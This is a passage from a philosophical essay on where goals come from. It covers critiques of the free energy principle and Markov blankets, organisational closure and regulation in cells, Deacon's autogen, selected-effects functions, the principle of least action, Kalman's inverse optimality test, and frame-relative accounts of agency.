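Aguilera and colleagues' other objection is that the average flow can differ from how a system actually moves. Suppose the middle bead of the three-bead string is at 2 micrometres. The external bead is then most likely to be at 1 micrometre, where the forces from its two springs balance, so its average velocity is zero. But the middle bead keeps jittering, and the external bead's most likely position moves with it at half its speed. The average flow does not capture this movement. In another of their examples,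 a system spirals in towards a resting point while the average flow points away from it.

### The replies and Bayesian mechanics

Friston and colleagues accepted some of Biehl and colleagues' observations but denied that any of them refuted the principle. They said it applies only where a blanket arises from sparse coupling, in which no variable is influenced by all the others, and admitted that early versions had not made this explicit. They also allowed solenoidal flow between external and sensory states, and between active and internal states. This lets the principle cover more lifelike systems, in which the environment can affect the senses differently from how the senses affect it.

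With one variable of each kind, however, their version has the same problem as the four-bead example. The most likely external state depends only on the sensory variable, and the most likely internal state depends only on the active variable, so the internal state does not determine a belief about the external state.

They regard the unlimited divergence as unremarkable because it reflects the difference between exact and approximate inference. This seems too generous. An approximation can be useful despite its errors, but if nothing limits them, there is little reason to call the process inference.

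Aguilera and colleagues note that defenders now claim the inference appears only on average, much as neuroscientists average a brain's responses to many repetitions of the same stimulus. They compare this to the claim that a population's behaviour maximises fitness on average, which is little help in predicting what any one animal will do. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, agree that the critique found an ambiguity in how earlier papers described the movement of the most likely state, but they argue that it misinterprets the relation between surprisal and variational free energy, especially where each reaches its minimum.

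Some supporters had similar doubts about the early proofs. Lancelot Da Costa co-wrote the 2020 reply. In his doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), he recalls that when he first worked with Friston, the principle was a physicist's intuition without rigorous foundations.

He and others have since developed a framework called Bayesian mechanics, which *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) describes in its subtitle as "a physics of and by beliefs". Some versions of the framework follow whole paths through the state space instead of momentary states. In these versions, the blanket separates the history of the inside from the history of the outside.

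This change resolves Biehl and colleagues' counterexample, in which the inside and outside were correlated because the blanket's past could not be worked out from its present state. The correlation disappears if we know the full history of the sensory and active variables, and the inside and outside started out independent. But the same is true of any two things that interact only through a third and have independent noise, so path-based blankets are even more common than the original kind. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) continues this work on paths and tries to connect the principle with integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness.

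### Statistical and physical boundaries

Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a tool for reasoning about networks of variables. For example, if a forecaster writes down the temperature from a thermometer, anyone who knows the thermometer's reading can ignore the weather when working out what she wrote. The reading separates her note from the weather in this sense, but it is not the boundary of an organism.

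In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2021), Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argue that supporters of the free energy principle shift from Pearl's sense of "Markov blanket" to Friston's. Pearl's blanket is part of a model and can change when the modeller adds or removes a variable, whereas Friston's is supposed to be a real boundary between an organism and its environment. They argue that the mathematics of Pearl's blankets does not establish such a boundary without further assumptions about what organisms are.

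In a string of ten beads, each of the eight beads between the ends is a blanket that separates the beads on its left from those on its right. The statistics give no reason to pick one of these divisions as the edge of a thing.

Friston and colleagues reply in effect that they define a thing as whatever has a Markov blanket. Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, add that blankets can be nested and need not coincide with the boundaries of cells or organisms. They warn that not every feature of such a model is a literal part of the system, but hold that an idealised model can still be scientifically useful. This is a reasonable defence of blankets as a modelling tool, but it also means that finding a blanket is not enough to identify an agent, because the modeller has already chosen the variables.

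### The candle and the cell

In 2013 Friston argued that a candle flame has no Markov blanket, because gas leaving its surface almost immediately destroys any pattern of interactions between its molecules. This is plausible if the variables describe particular molecules. But if they describe the temperature and the amount of fuel vapour at fixed distances from the wick, the flame keeps much the same pattern for hours. Cells also replace their molecules, but more slowly.

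The difference between a candle and a cell therefore depends on which variables and timescale someone chooses. A biologist might distinguish them by the cell's ability to make and repair the parts that keep it going, but the principle does not require a system to do this.

### How far ahead a model reaches

Beni and Friston accept that the principle applies to many things without purposes in the usual sense. They say that evolution and a cup of tea cooling to room temperature are both goal-directed in a basic way. To distinguish these from animals that plan, they propose temporal depth, which is how far into the future a system's model of the world and of its own actions reaches.

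A system with a deep model reduces expected free energy, which it can calculate before acting. The expected free energy of a course of action is the expected surprisal of its outcomes minus the expected gain in information. Beni and Friston give the example of a woman whose tea may be too hot. She can either add cold milk or take a careful sip.

Suppose her model gives a pleasant drink a probability of 0.6, a lukewarm one 0.3 and a scalding one 0.1. The surprisals are 0.51, 1.20 and 2.30 nats. The tea is equally likely to be pleasant or scalding. If she adds enough milk to make it lukewarm either way, she learns nothing about how hot it was, so her expected free energy is the full 1.20 nats. If she takes a sip, the expected surprisal is higher, at 1.41, but she gains 0.69 nats of information by finding out which it is, which brings her expected free energy down to 0.71. She therefore sips,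 because that is the lower of the two.

Beni and Friston think some systems, which they call "strange" particles, have to include their own actions in their models. A strange particle's active states do not directly influence its internal states, so it has to infer its own actions from their effects on its sensory states.

On this account, a goal is an intended future state that may never come about. This is a clear improvement on treating goals as the states a system usually occupies. A cat at an empty mousehole can have the goal of catching a mouse, because its model includes a mouse that might emerge.

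Temporal depth also ranks the candle below the cat. But it does not clearly rank the candle below the cell, since Beni and Friston say a single cell may lack advanced agency. *E. coli* has a short memory for nutrient concentrations but shows no sign of considering what would happen if it acted differently. A heating controller that uses tomorrow's weather forecast to compare schedules does look ahead. Beni and Friston could accept ranking the controller above the bacterium, though many biologists would not.

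They also say that systems that plan are non-Markovian, meaning that their future depends on more than their present state, whereas the tea's future depends only on how hot it is now. But if we include the woman's memories and expectations in her present state, her next action may depend only on that state too. Whether a system counts as non-Markovian therefore depends on what we include in its state.

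They also don't give a unit of depth or a procedure for measuring it. Several models with different depths may fit the same behaviour, and a modeller can describe even a simple reflex as the result of a plan. An experimenter could test for planning by changing the later consequences of an action and seeing whether the animal changes what it does now. This would give evidence about the animal that fitting a deep model to its past behaviour would not.

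### A theory or a way of describing

Beni and Friston call the free energy principle a principle of least action and say that one can always describe organisms and cognitive systems as adjusting themselves so that their expectations match what they sense. If such a description is always possible, no behaviour could count against it.

Physicists accept such principles in mechanics, where a planet's orbit makes a quantity called the action stationary. This principle is useful because they can work out the action from the planet's mass and the forces on it, then predict an orbit they have not observed. In the free energy principle, the corresponding quantity is the steady-state density or the probability of different paths. A biologist usually has to learn these from the organism's behaviour, so the principle describes that behaviour without predicting it.

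Friston and colleagues themselves call the general argument, taken alone, "just a theoretical exercise". It becomes practical when a modeller writes down what a system expects and simulates it acting accordingly. Biehl and colleagues' objections do not apply to such models, because the modeller assumes that the agent minimises free energy. But the modeller also chooses the preferred outcomes, as an engineer chooses a thermostat's set point.

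Models of this kind are falsifiable. In 2023 Takuya Isomura, Friston and colleagues grew neurons from rat brains on a grid of electrodes and stimulated them with patterns mixed from two hidden sources. Over repeated sessions, some neurons came to respond mainly to one source. The researchers fitted a model of inference to early recordings and used it to predict later changes in the network, with some success. Drugs that altered the neurons' excitability disrupted learning as the model predicted altered prior beliefs would.

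This is good evidence that the model describes how these networks learn to separate the sources. It is much weaker evidence for the general principle, because if the predictions had failed, the researchers could have tried a different model of what the neurons expected. The neurons also could not change the stimuli, so the experiment tested inference but not the pursuit of a goal.

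## Where do a system's own goals come from?

A thermostat that holds a room at 25 °C when its dial reads 20 °C is faulty only because its user wanted 20 °C. If the user comes to prefer 25 °C, the fault stops mattering, though nothing in the device has changed. Whether a cell is malfunctioning doesn't seem to depend on anyone's wishes. If the pumps in a bacterium's membrane stop working and salt floods in, something has gone wrong for the bacterium even if no one observes it.

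García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, observes that chemical reactions can be correct or incorrect only in living things, where a process can fail to produce an effect the organism needs. A synthesis that yields tar fails only by the chemist's standard, since the molecules reacted as such molecules do. A theory of a system's own goals therefore needs a standard that the system can fail to meet and that nobody outside the system chose.

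Attractors alone do not give a system goals of its own. Barandiaran and Rama point out that if a goal is whatever state a system ends up in, the system can never fail, and the main goal of every living thing is to die. Feedback alone is not enough either. *Organisational teleology 2.0* (Bich, 2024) recalls the philosopher Hans Jonas's objection to cybernetics that a feedback mechanism by itself serves a purpose without having one of its own.

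### Parts that maintain one another

In 1967 the psychologist Jean Piaget introduced the idea of organisational closure, in which the parts of a system produce and maintain the conditions that the other parts need to work. Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio made the idea more exact in 2015 by defining it in terms of constraints. A constraint is a structure that channels a process and stays unchanged during it. For example, a pipe directs the flow of water, and an enzyme speeds up a reaction and comes out of it intact. Constraints wear out over longer periods, and the enzyme may fall apart within days.

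In a system with closure, each constraint depends on another for its production or upkeep, and that one depends in turn, directly or through others, on the first. A very simplified cell has three:

- The membrane keeps in the small molecules from which the cell builds its ribosomes.
- The ribosomes assemble the enzymes.
- The enzymes make the lipids that renew the membrane.

As a diagram, this is

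membrane → ribosomes → enzymes → membrane

where each arrow means "helps to produce or maintain". Food still enters and waste still leaves, so the loop is closed only in its constraints. If one arrow fails, the other parts eventually fail too. A thermostat has no such loop. Its sensor, switch and heater act on one another, but none of them makes or repairs the others.

In 2017 Mossio and Bich used closure to define a system's goal as maintaining the conditions it needs to exist, as far as its own activity can affect them. A cell's enzymes exist today because enzymes renewed the membrane yesterday, so the parts' effects can explain their existence without a cause in the future. A pendulum's resting point is only an effect of its motion, not a goal, because being at rest does nothing to keep the bob or the string in existence.

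This definition may include too much. García-Valdecasas describes a ring of three substances in which A catalyses the production of B, B catalyses the production of C, and C catalyses the production of A. He uses it against an earlier theory of self-producing systems, but catalysts are constraints, so the ring seems to have closure too, and it is hard to see what its goal would be. New molecules of A don't benefit the old ones, and "the set" is only a name for all the molecules together. He objects to closure itself because it doesn't specify who or what benefits. Mossio and Bich also left open whether whirlpools and convection cells qualify, because the pattern of flow in a sense constrains the particles that make it up.

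### Control and mistakes

Bich now finds closure alone too crude because it is all or nothing. The cell lives if the loop continues and dies if it stops, so on this account a living cell could never be doing badly. Closure also leaves out much of how cells control their processes, which don't all run whenever the materials are available. For example, a cell breaks down glucose to make ATP when its ATP is low, divides only at certain times, and makes only some of its possible proteins at once.

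Bich therefore adds regulatory control, in which some constraints act on other constraints according to conditions inside or outside the cell. An enzyme called a kinase, for instance, can switch metabolic enzymes on or off when a signal molecule is present. The cell also builds the kinase, so the controller is part of the loop it controls. In Bich's terms, closure gives a system a goal, and regulation lets it actively pursue that goal.

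This resembles Ashby's second feedback loop, except that no designer chose the limits, which depend on what the cell's loop of constraints needs to continue. A regulated cell can also make a mistake and survive it. Adler's bacteria, which swam towards chemicals they could not use as food, are presumably an example, because a response that usually helps to maintain the cell only used up energy in this case.

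Whirlpools and convection cells do not meet the revised definition. Bich argues that they have only one constraint, so they have no division of labour and nothing that could act as a controller. He leaves open whether ecosystems meet the definition, since some may have closure but nobody has shown that they regulate themselves.

The revision depends on being able to tell a controller from an ordinary constraint. Many enzymes slow down because their product blocks the site where the reaction happens, which is closer to relaxation than to regulation. Others have a separate site that binds a signal molecule. In 1962 John Gerhart and Arthur Pardee treated one of these enzymes with heat or mercury compounds, and it stopped responding to its signal but went on catalysing its reaction. The treatment cut the link between signal and response while the parts went on working, as in Nagel's amended condition,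 so biochemists can identify at least some controllers by experiment.

### Goals in behaviour

Self-maintenance gives an organism one overall goal, but organisms also have specific, temporary goals, as when a cat waits at a mousehole. Barandiaran and Rama try to explain these goals by extending closure from metabolism to behaviour, starting with habits. Each time an animal performs a habit, it strengthens the nerve connections and muscles that make the next performance easier. Habits also depend on one another. Reaching into a fridge, for example, requires shifting one's weight without falling over. Together, habits form a web that has its own conditions for continuing, although the web still needs a living body.

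A goal, on this account, is a second-order constraint. It favours some movements over others until the animal achieves it, and then gives way to another goal. Barandiaran and Rama require three things of goal-directed behaviour:

- It starts in relation to the goal.
- It can adjust to disturbances, or switch to another method if something blocks the first.
- It ends in a way that depends on the result. Success leads on to another activity, while failure leads the animal to try again, try something else or give up in favour of another goal that fits with the rest of its behaviour.

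A broken washing machine that repeats the same programme forever does not meet the last requirement. A robot that stops at the end of its instructions does not meet it either, if failing would have made no difference to what it did next.

Barandiaran and Rama's main example of error is one that infants make at about 8 to 12 months. An experimenter hides a toy in place A at least three times, and the infant finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it in place B while the infant watches. After a few seconds' delay, the infant reaches for A. The error is more reliable the more often the toy was in A. But if someone moves the infant to the other side of the table before the last trial, so that B is now where A was relative to the infant's body, the infant repeats the movement and finds the toy. Barandiaran and Rama interpret the error as a failure to coordinate a practised movement with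 the goal of finding the toy.

This account of the mistake is plausible, but self-maintenance contributes little to it, because missing a toy once hardly threatens an infant's web of habits. The reach is wrong because it fails to achieve the infant's immediate goal, so an experimenter needs an independent way to identify that goal. The experimenter might use Powers's test for the controlled variable, for instance by checking whether the infant keeps searching until it has the toy.

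### The autogen

Terrence Deacon takes a different approach and looks for the simplest chemical system that could have a goal. His candidate is the autogen, a hypothetical particle resembling a virus that needs no host cell. Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023), in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, describe how it would work:

1. Two catalysts, A and B, each speed up the formation of the other from raw materials around them, so both multiply faster and faster.
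2. The reactions also produce a by-product whose molecules fit together into a closed shell, like the proteins that enclose a virus.
3. The by-product is most concentrated where catalysis is fastest, so shells tend to form there and enclose some A and B.
4. A closed shell cuts the catalysts off from their raw materials. The reactions stop, but A and B can no longer drift apart.
5. If something breaks the shell where raw materials are available, the catalysts start working again, produce more by-product, and a new shell forms. If the contents have spread out, more than one shell may form, and the autogen has reproduced.

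Alone, catalysis and shell growth would each soon end. The catalysts would use up their raw materials or drift apart, and the growing shell would run out of molecules to add. When they occur together, catalysis supplies molecules for the shell, and the shell stops catalysis before the raw materials are gone. Variants that repair themselves better could then spread by natural selection.

Deacon and García-Valdecasas contrast the autogen with dissipative structures such as whirlpools, which tend to use up the gradient that sustains them. They call such processes terminal because they run until they can go no further. An autogen instead tends towards a closed state that preserves its ability to start again. They base the contrast partly on the principle of maximum entropy production, which has a mixed record, and some dissipative structures don't use up their gradient. A convection cell in a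 pan, for example, does not exhaust the stove's heat. However, the contrast needs only the weaker claim that nothing in a dissipative structure protects it when the gradient runs out.

It is less clear that the autogen has a goal. An intact one is as inert as a virus outside a cell, so it does nothing on its own behalf until it breaks. It appears to have closure, because its catalysts and shell maintain each other, but to lack a separate controller, so it would probably not satisfy Bich's revised definition. García-Valdecasas argues that the beneficiary is the whole, whose integrity the linked processes preserve. After enough repairs, though, few of the original molecules may remain, so the beneficiary must be the pattern of dependence between molecules. The ring of A, B and C also has such a pattern, but the autogen's can survive a shortage.

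Nobody appears to have built an autogen. Deacon and García-Valdecasas treat it as a model and call its properties "hypothetically likely". Chemists have produced its two component processes, self-assembly and reciprocal catalysis, separately. In 1955 Heinz Fraenkel-Conrat and Robley Williams reassembled tobacco mosaic virus from its purified protein and RNA, and in 2009 Tracey Lincoln and Gerald Joyce made two RNA enzymes that each assembled the other. A set of catalysts whose by-product forms the shell is still missing.

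### Selection as the source of the norm

On the selected-effects view, which the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed, a trait's function is whatever effect led natural selection to favour it in the organism's ancestors. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping sound, but only pumping helped ancestors to survive, so pumping is the heart's function. A malformed heart that has never pumped is still supposed to pump. The view therefore has a simple explanation of error, which is that an organ can fail to do what its predecessors did.

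Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that natural selection cannot be the original source of goals. When an artificial agent learns to maximise a numerical reward, an engineer supplies the reward and so sets the agent's standard of success. An animal's rewards may come from set points such as its normal body temperature, and those set points may come from evolution. But natural selection requires things that already maintain and copy themselves, so the explanation of goals has to end with those things.

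This shows that self-maintenance came before selection, but not that self-maintenance already had a purpose. A defender of the selected-effects theory could say that the first self-copying particles had no goals, and that their parts acquired functions only once selection had favoured some variants over others.

### Goals that are good for something

Bedau holds that pendulums and marbles lack a beneficiary, something that benefits from their behavior. He imagines a creature whose organ of balance is something like a marble in a bowl. The marble rolls back to the bottom exactly as it would in a bowl on a table, but this now benefits the creature, so the organ has a function. A marble in a bowl also has a function when a person uses it to check whether a surface is steady.

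According to Bedau, something is good for a thing if it promotes or partly constitutes that thing's interests, and those interests do not depend on how much anyone else values the thing. Water is good in this sense for a plant, which presumably wants nothing, but not for a bathtub vortex.

Bedau acknowledges that explaining why plants have interests and vortices do not would take a theory of value. Organisational closure could partly help by identifying which things maintain themselves through their own parts, but it would not show that continuing to exist is good for them. In reply to a related worry, Bedau argues that biologists can find out whether a plant is healthy by studying it, so benefits of this kind need not be a matter of opinion. That seems right for health, but physicists would still have to define "benefit" before they could measure it.

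### Three difficult cases

The table applies each theory to the three cases over which the theories differ most: a cell that has just formed by chance and has no ancestors, a candle flame that maintains itself, and a Pacific salmon that acts against its own survival by swimming upriver to spawn and die. Most of the verdicts follow from the theories' definitions and are not stated in the sources.

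| Theory | Chance-formed cell | Candle flame | Salmon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mossio and Bich: closure alone | Has goals | Unclear | Spawning is a goal only if closure spans generations |
| Bich: closure with control | Has goals | No goal | As above |
| Barandiaran and Rama: web of habits | No behavioural goals without habits | No goal | Spawning can be a goal, but does not preserve the web |
| Deacon and García-Valdecasas: linked processes | Has goals | No goal | Spawning is a goal, as it passes the organisation on |
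| Millikan and Neander: selected effects | No goals yet | No goal | Spawning is a goal |
| Bedau: benefit | Has goals if it has interests | No goal | Spawning is a goal if it benefits the offspring |

The chance-formed cell is a serious problem for the selected-effects theory. It would pump out salt and repair its membrane like an ordinary cell, but under the theory its pumps would have no function, so a broken one would not be malfunctioning. Millikan accepted a similar consequence in 1984, when she wrote that an accidental double of a person would have no beliefs or intentions because it would have the wrong history. This is hard for a physicist to accept, because no measurement of two identical cells could show which of them had goals.

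A candle flame melts and vaporises the wax it burns, so it helps to maintain itself. Hamidi and Deacon exclude it because it quickly approaches the equilibrium at which it goes out. But yeast in a flask of sugar solution also use up their sugar. Many yeast cells then slow their metabolism and can start growing again days later if someone adds sugar, whereas new wax does not relight a candle. Whether a system can survive a shortage therefore distinguishes yeast from a flame better than whether it causes one.

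Salmon that die after spawning are the hardest case for theories that base goals on the individual's own maintenance. In 2011 Cristian Saborido, Mossio and Alvaro Moreno answered that parents and offspring can form a single organisation extended in time, which reproduction helps to maintain. This accounts for the salmon, but it makes the theory more like selected effects because it explains the goal partly by the lineage. It would not help to explain why a person smokes. Barandiaran and Rama's web of habits gives a better explanation of smoking, since a habit can maintain itself at the body's expense. They also describe a migrating bird that keeps heading for a breeding ground where it can no longer survive. Reaching the breeding ground is still the bird's goal, even though it would do the bird no good.

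### From self-maintenance to agency

In June 2026 Amahury López-Díaz and Carlos Gershenson proposed, in *A Matter of Time*, to separate four conditions that earlier theories often combine:

- **Autonomy:** the system regenerates the constraints that make it up, while matter passes through it.
- **Goal-directedness:** its activity tends to keep it viable.
- **Agency:** it adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen, and this anticipation comes from its own organisation.
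- **Open-endedness:** it can rebuild the variables, ways of measuring, means of acting and norms that will define its viability in future.

One approach starts from a diagram of a cell in which the parts fabricate and assemble one another, then deletes relations from it to obtain weaker organisations. These form only a partial order, because two weakened systems may each lack something the other has. The approach also adds time to the diagram, since constraints act, decay and regenerate at different rates. A system can therefore maintain itself only if it replaces each part before its loss damages the others.

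By these definitions, an autogen would probably be autonomous and goal-directed but not an agent, because no part of it anticipates anything. A thermostat would not be autonomous.

They propose a provisional set of empirical signatures to make such verdicts testable. One is semantic closure, in which a system's symbols help build the machinery that reads them, as genes do when they encode the proteins that copy and translate DNA. The others are complementarity between measurement and control, anticipatory adjustment, the reconstruction of affordances (the possibilities for action that surroundings offer), syntactic open-endedness, and skill learning corrected by viability.

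Biologists have some evidence that bacteria anticipate changes in their environment. When *E. coli* enters a mammal's gut, the temperature rises before oxygen falls. In 2008 Ilias Tagkopoulos and colleagues found that a rise in temperature alone makes the bacteria turn down genes they need for using oxygen, which prepares them for the drop. When the researchers grew the bacteria in conditions where warmth came before a rise in oxygen, this link weakened within 100 generations. Because the change took generations, it points to selection rather than learning by individual cells. Whether this counts as agency depends on whether a cell must be able to revise the anticipation it inherits.

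## Is the goal in the system or in the observer's description?

According to organisational theories, a cell's goals belong to the cell itself, regardless of how anyone sees it. The opposing view is that goals belong to a description that an observer may choose to adopt. Its supporters can point out that an observer determined to find a goal will find one in anything, including a stone.

### Goals that fit any behaviour

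Anyone who knows how a system behaves can write a utility function that its behaviour maximises. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an essay about advanced AI, describes a creature that lies on the ground and twitches, and supplies a utility function that equals 1 if the creature does whatever it in fact does in each situation. The twitching maximises this function.

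An even simpler function gives every outcome the same value, so all behaviour maximises it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) traces this point to early work on inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour. It adds that one can view a rock as having the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing all observers that it is a rock.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out the argument as the AI researcher Rohin Shah used it. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function does not make behaviour goal-directed. The argument is sound, but it refutes only one definition of goal-directedness. To show that goals exist only in descriptions, one would also have to show that no better definition is available.

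### The principle of least action

Physics has a less contrived example. Physicists can describe a falling rock as if it chose its path by comparing all the paths to the place where it ends up. For each path *x*(*t*) between a given start and a given end, in a given time, they calculate the action, which is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, added up over the journey:

*S* = ∫ (½*mẋ*² − *V*(*x*)) d*t*

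A one-kilogram rock dropped from rest falls 4.9 metres in a second, and the action for this path is 32 joule-seconds. If the rock covered the same distance in the same time at a steady speed, the action would be 36. The real path has the lowest action of all paths between the same two points in the same time, so the rock seems to pursue a goal.

But the principle is equivalent to the ordinary law of motion. Shift the path slightly by an amount *η*(*t*) that is zero at both ends. After an integration by parts, the action changes by

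δ*S* = −∫ (*mẍ* + *V*′(*x*)) *η* d*t*

This is zero for every possible shift only if *mẍ* = −*V*′(*x*), which is Newton's law for a force −*V*′(*x*). A rule about the force at each moment gives the same path, so the rock needs no information about its destination.

The principle of least action also requires only that the action be stationary, meaning that small changes to the path do not change it to first order. For example, a pendulum with a period of two seconds could hang at rest for *t* seconds or make one small swing to the side and back in that time. The action of the swing minus the action of staying at rest has the same sign as 1/*t*² − 1, so staying at rest has the lower action over half a second, but the swing has the lower action over a second and a half. If low action were the pendulum's goal, hanging at rest would fail to achieve it over any interval longer than one second.

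If someone hits the rock with a bat on the way down, it lands somewhere else, and the principle describes the path to the new landing place equally well. The physicist supplies the end point, and the rock shows no tendency to reach it despite disturbances. A torpedo, by contrast, turns back towards the ship after following the wrong sound for a while.

### When a restriction restores content

A claim about a system's goals can be proved wrong if it limits in advance what may count as a goal. Suppose a controller heats a room from 18 °C to 20 °C, cools it back to 18 °C, and repeats this all day, although it could hold either temperature without using fuel. If any utility function is allowed, this behavior is optimal under a function that rewards the cycle. If utility may depend only on the temperature at each moment, minus the cost of fuel, no function fits, because staying at the better of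 the two temperatures would always score at least as well on temperature and use no fuel.

The engineer Rudolf Kalman found an exact version of such a limit. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), he asked which cost functions, if any, a given control law minimizes. He considered linear systems with a single control input *u* and a state that the controller can measure completely. The usual cost function for such a system adds up weighted squares of the deviations and the control effort over time, with no negative weights.

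His answer uses the return difference. Cut the feedback loop at one point, send in a steady oscillation of frequency *ω* and size one, and see what comes back round the loop. The difference between what went in and what came back is 1 + *L*(i*ω*), where *L* describes the effect of the whole loop. A stable law is optimal for some cost of the usual kind if and only if

|1 + *L*(i*ω*)| ≥ 1 at every frequency *ω*

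The proportional thermostat with *k* = 1 and *K* = 9 passes. For a room of heat capacity *C*,

|1 + *L*|² = (*ω*²*C*² + 100) / (*ω*²*C*² + 1)

so the return difference falls from 10 for very slow oscillations towards 1 for very fast ones and never goes below it. The law is optimal for the cost 99*x*² + *u*², where *x* and *u* are departures from the temperature and heating at which the room settles.

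However, this does not recover the 20 °C set on the dial. With 0 °C outside, the room settles at 18 °C, and the control law is equally ideal for a customer who wants 18 °C and dislikes changes in the heating and for one who wants 18.2 °C and dislikes using heat at all.

For a law that fails, take a frictionless cart on a track. A motor accelerates it by *u* = −*x* − *bv*, where *x* is its distance from a mark and *v* its speed. Here

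|1 + *L*|² = ((1 − *ω*²)² + *b*²*ω*²) / *ω*⁴

which is at least one at every frequency only if *b*² ≥ 2. With *b* = 2 the return difference at *ω* = 2 is 1.25, and the law is optimal for the cost *x*² + 2*v*² + *u*². With *b* = 1 it is only 0.90. The cart still comes to rest at the mark, but the matching cost would be *x*² − *v*² + *u*², which rewards the cart for moving and so is not of the usual kind.

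An experimenter could see the difference in how far the cart overshoots. Released from rest, the cart with *b* = 1 overshoots the mark by 16% of its starting distance, while no law of this form that passes Kalman's test overshoots by more than about 4%. According to Molander and Willems, in *Synthesis of State Feedback Control Laws*, a loop that passes the test also stays stable if its gain halves or grows without limit, or if its response lags by up to 60° of a cycle. The cart with *b* = 1 stays stable only up to a lag of 52°. *Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020) applies the result to the Pendubot, a two-link arm that a controller balances upright.

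So "this controller is optimal" can be false if the cost stays within Kalman's limits. Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality*, proved that the claim is again uninformative for stabilising linear laws if the cost may also include products of state and control, because every such law is then optimal for infinitely many strictly positive quadratic costs.

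One of their proofs starts from the cost (*u* + *Kx*)², where *u* = −*Kx* is the given law. This charges the controller for departing from what it does anyway, so it is the twitching creature's utility function in another form. They then add, at each step, the fall in a quantity that depends only on the state. Over a whole run these falls add up to a total fixed by the starting point, so they do not affect which law is best, but they can make the cost positive everywhere. For the cart with *b* = 1, the method can give

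2*x*² + *v*² + 2*u*² + *xv* + 3*xu* + 2*vu*

The term 3*xu* is negative when the motor pushes against the displacement, so this cost function partly rewards pushing back regardless of where the cart ends up.

Only laws that fail to stabilise the system are still excluded, so calling a law optimal in this wider sense adds nothing to calling it stable. Kalman's limit is more informative and has a rationale, because it confines the goal to the cart's position, its speed and the effort used. However, his result covers only linear systems. Later researchers have extended inverse optimality to nonlinear systems, but *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (2024) finds very few global results for systems described by partial differential equations, which include most moving fluids.

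### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues conclude, partly from the zero reward function, that whether a system is an agent depends on choices the observer makes first. They divide a 2009 definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde into four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs to pursue that goal.

Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick illustrates the first condition. The stick seems to be part of the person when they feel their way with it, and part of their surroundings when they examine it. The second condition explains why a wall does not act when a wrecking ball knocks it over, whereas a bird acts when it flaps its wings. Zachary Kenton and colleagues made this precise in 2023 with a method for finding agents in a causal model, a diagram of which variables influence which. But whether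 the method finds an agent can depend on the choice of variables.

Abel and colleagues note that a broken thermostat whose output never changes still fits the goal of producing that output, so the observer needs a further principle to dismiss that goal as meaningless. Whether a system adapts also depends on the standard used. A rule that turns a heater on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C adapts if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change, because it responds to 19 °C in the same way every day.

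Abel and colleagues call the four choices together a reference frame and argue that agency can only be measured relative to one. They describe their argument as "purely philosophical" and leave a mathematical definition of frames and a proof to later work. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), which is about AI agents, goes further and argues that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively.

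### Is the choice arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues also call these choices arbitrary. Their examples support this if "arbitrary" means only that a system's behaviour does not determine the frame. The claim that no frame is better than another is much stronger, and many physical quantities depend on a choice without being arbitrary in that sense.

Velocity depends on the frame of reference. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train travelling at 30 metres per second is moving at 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Anyone can convert one figure into the other, and observers in both frames agree on how fast two passengers are approaching each other. Abel and colleagues offer no comparable rule for converting between frames of agency, and without one it is hard to say which facts about an agent are the same in all of them. Some clearly are,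 such as the fact that a decoy turns a torpedo's rudder whether we count the sensor as part of the torpedo or part of its surroundings.

Coarse-grained entropy, *k* ln *W*, is a closer comparison, because the number *W* of microscopic arrangements that count as the same depends on which variables an observer uses. Suppose someone removes a partition between half a mole of argon-36 and half a mole of argon-40 at the same temperature and pressure. The entropy stays the same for a chemist who treats all argon alike, but rises by 5.8 joules per kelvin for a physicist who distinguishes the isotopes. With membranes that let through only one isotope, the physicist could have obtained up to 1,700 joules of work from the mixing at 300 kelvin, which the chemist's description does not account for.

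Both entropies are correct for their own variables, but which variables people need depends on what they can do with the gas. Descriptions of goals also differ in how useful they are. A description of the torpedo that includes the direction of the noise predicts how the torpedo will respond to a decoy. Saying that a rock has the goal of convincing observers it is a rock doesn't help predict what it will do in a new situation. A cell's organisation may also give observers a reason to draw the boundary at its membrane rather than somewhere in the water outside.

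Virgo and colleagues distinguish the physical interaction between a regulator and its environment, which experiments can study, from the target set, which the observer imposes. The target may come from the designer's specification for a robot, or stand in for a biologist's hypothesis about an organism's evolutionary history. Such a hypothesis can be wrong, so evidence can bear on a goal even when an observer imposes it.

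Two frames may still serve equally well in some cases, and the thermostat's equation does allow us to treat the winter air as the controller. Abel and colleagues suggest choosing between frames by how well each one predicts or explains, a criterion they connect with Dennett's intentional stance.

### The intentional stance as mathematics

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, give conditions for treating a system as if it had beliefs and a goal. They leave open whether a true agent needs something more. They assume the observer knows the system's whole policy, including how it would respond to inputs it may never receive, and they ignore its internal states.

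The observer imagines a teleo-environment for the system. It takes in the system's actions, sends back sensor readings, and at each step may also produce a success signal, which the system never receives. The system's policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher probability of producing success at least once. If the policy is optimal, the observer can consistently say that the system believes its surroundings work like the teleo-environment and that it wants success.

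The teleo-environment therefore combines belief-like and desire-like features in a single object, which McGregor and colleagues call a normative-epistemic state. It need not resemble the system's real surroundings. This is a deliberate difference from the free energy principle, whose supporters tend to look for one privileged set of beliefs about the system's actual environment.
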